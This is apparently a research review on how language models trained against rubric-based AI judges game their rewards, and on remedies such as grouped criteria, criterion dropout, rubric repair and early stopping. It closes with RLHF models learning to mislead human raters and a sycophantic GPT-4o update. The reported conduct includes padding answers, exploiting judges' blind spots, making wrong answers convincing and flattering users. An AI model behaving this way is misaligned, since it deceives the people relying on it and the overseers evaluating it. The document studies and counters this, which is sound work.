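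ProRubric, an alternative to summing the criteria, sorts them into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time each and the third 20% of the time. If these chances are independent, the policy gets the group's weight 16% of the time. Raising one of the easy criteria to 100% would increase this to 18%, while raising the hard one by the same 10 points, to 30%, would increase it to 24%. With a sum of equally weighted criteria, both improvements would raise the average score by the same amount.

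Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels its credit whatever else the answer contains. Delaying urgent care is one example.

| Reward used in medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
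| Same criteria in groups, word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One score from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion about relevance | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping alone recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is close to the variation between training runs. Asking the judge for a single score did as well as the full method and is much simpler. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that one score worked better than a sum.

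The last two rows suggest that Mahmoud and colleagues were right too. Adding one criterion, that an answer should stick to the question and suit the person asking, helped the weighted sum almost as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the new criterion closely resembles the physicians' criteria. Still, the aggregation rule and the missing requirements both seem to matter, and fixing both gave the best result.

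None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so it still rewards longer answers, and the model trained with it wrote answers about three times as long as the untrained model's.

Imitation did better in medicine. The researchers also trained the model to copy example answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts on a rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its overall HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. The comparison isn't clean, because the result also depends on how good the examples were. In science, imitation lowered the model's score on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond but raised it on ResearchQA, which asks for written answers. Still, the medical result fits the charity's experience. Using a flawed score to choose among six answers is much safer than training a policy to raise that score.

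### Why writing and dialogue held up

The researchers repeated the experiment in other fields, using four general criteria for appropriateness. Appropriateness scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the trained model almost every time in writing. They preferred it more often than not in dialogue, so the fall in appropriateness there didn't outweigh the improvements.

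One reason is that the easiest trick, naming an item without discussing it, barely worked in these fields. In medicine, it earned 32% as much reward as adding a substantial passage that nobody had asked for. The figure was 13% in dialogue and 7% in writing, where mentioning suspense doesn't make a story suspenseful and the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

This can't be the whole explanation, because naming items earned nothing in science either, and appropriateness still fell there. The science policy added correct but unnecessary material. The writing rubrics also rewarded extra material, and the researchers leave open why writing improved anyway. They suggest that the writing policy may have worked the material into the text instead of adding it at the end. Readers of a story may also welcome detail that would get in the way of a worried parent. Four fields are too few to identify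 the cause, since they differ in both their rubrics and their tasks.

### AI models judged the damage

Almost all the evidence so far about rubric training, including the evidence that answers got worse, comes from AI judges. No physicians rated the trained models' answers in either study.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its main judge. The model's agreement with physicians' earlier verdicts was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was wider on criteria about how complex a response should be, where the model scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57. This is a concern because the main complaint is that answers have become too long.

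Other judges agreed on the direction of the change but not its size. Appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28 when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge. In science, the two rubric-free judges contradicted each other. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%. DeepSeek seems to have given more weight to the completeness of the trained model's answers than to their length, a tradeoff people might also disagree about.

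The medical results are more convincing because judges from several companies found a decline both with and without rubrics, though the figure of "28 points worse" is one model's estimate.

### Changing which criteria count

One remedy is to vary the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of them at each update. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy the criterion "well organised" no longer earns credit for it every time.

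Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked it every 20 updates with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. With the full rubric in medicine, the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% near update 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% over the last 200 of 600 updates. Dropping half the criteria raised that late average to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

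The best scores during training were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout slows the decline more than it improves the policy. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

Randomly removing criteria works less well when some of them overlap. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the results further.

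*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports that during training on chat requests, the total score kept rising while the score on criteria about conciseness fell. Those criteria were few and carried little weight, so the policy could score worse on them and still raise its total.

Their remedy sorts the criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. It works out each answer's advantage within every dimension separately and then averages the advantages. An answer now has to beat the others on most dimensions, however many criteria each contains. They compared this with dropout on Qwen3-4B, averaging scores over the last 200 of 600 updates:

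| Reward | Chat (Arena-Hard) | Science (ResearchQA) | Science (GPQA) | Medicine (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Dropping 30% of criteria | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| Dropping 50% of criteria | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Balancing helped most in chat and science, where the rubrics were most lopsided. But balancing by simply averaging the dimensions' raw scores gave 64.8 in chat, worse than the ordinary rubric, because dimensions whose scores varied widely dominated the total.

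Balancing can't add a requirement that is missing from the rubric, so Xia and colleagues also tried a reward model trained on people's overall preferences. Used alone, this model reached 77.1 in chat, well above every rubric method in the table. The chat result rose to 79.6 when they combined the balanced dimensions with the part of the model's score that the rubric didn't already explain. The chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, measures which answers a judge prefers, so it probably favours this kind of reward. The researchers had no similar reward models for medicine or science.

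### Repairing the rubric before training

In the first step of the test for when splitting is safe, an expert tries to write a bad result that passes. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, the answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but then place it in Asia. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs up to seven times.

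The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better answer was already known. Repairing the rubrics raised the share of pairs they ranked correctly from 70.1% to 77.1% and hardly increased the number of criteria. When the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing an actual bad answer, the share rose only to 71.7%.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. For Qwen3-4B on Arena-Hard, training on unrepaired rubrics left the score at about 73, while training on repaired ones raised it to 76.2. However, the researchers tested only the finished policies, not their quality during training, so the results don't show whether a policy trained for longer would eventually find new gaps in the rubrics. The method also relies on a model to recognise defects, and any defect the model misses will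 stay in the rubric.

### Checking from outside and stopping early

Developers can also leave the reward as it is and watch for when it stops helping. This requires a check that isn't used in training, such as a stronger judge that compares whole answers without seeing the rubric. In the dropout experiment, saving the ordinary policy at its peak near update 240 would have given 31.2%, at least as good as the late average with dropout.

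The check has to stay outside the reward, because a policy trained on it can learn to exploit the check's mistakes too. Using the check to choose among a dozen saved versions of a policy is fairly safe, since the set is small.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The closer that likelihood is to the likelihood with the rubric, the more of the rubric's requirements the policy has absorbed. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score, however, was still at or near its highest when training ended.

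Early stopping only works if quality rises before it falls. In a repeat of the medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 updates, so there was no good moment to stop. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help much. When it was strong enough to keep appropriateness at 49.3, most of the gain in coverage disappeared, in line with what Gao and colleagues found.

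### Gaming human approval

The problem remains when people replace the model judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward a policy for answers that people approve of. A policy can earn more approval by answering better or by making wrong answers more convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, over 150 hours of evaluation, and compared their verdicts with the correct ones. After RLHF, people's false-positive rate rose by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems. The researchers had used ordinary rewards and had not tried to make the model misleading. The models are old, but the same incentive applies to any policy whose work is hard to check.

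Approval can also mislead when nobody makes a factual mistake. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

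The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, they seemed to like the model. Such trials use thumbs-up ratings as one of their measures, so they shared a weakness with the new reward and were a poor check on it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

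OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to change its training and the model's instructions to discourage sycophancy. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good.
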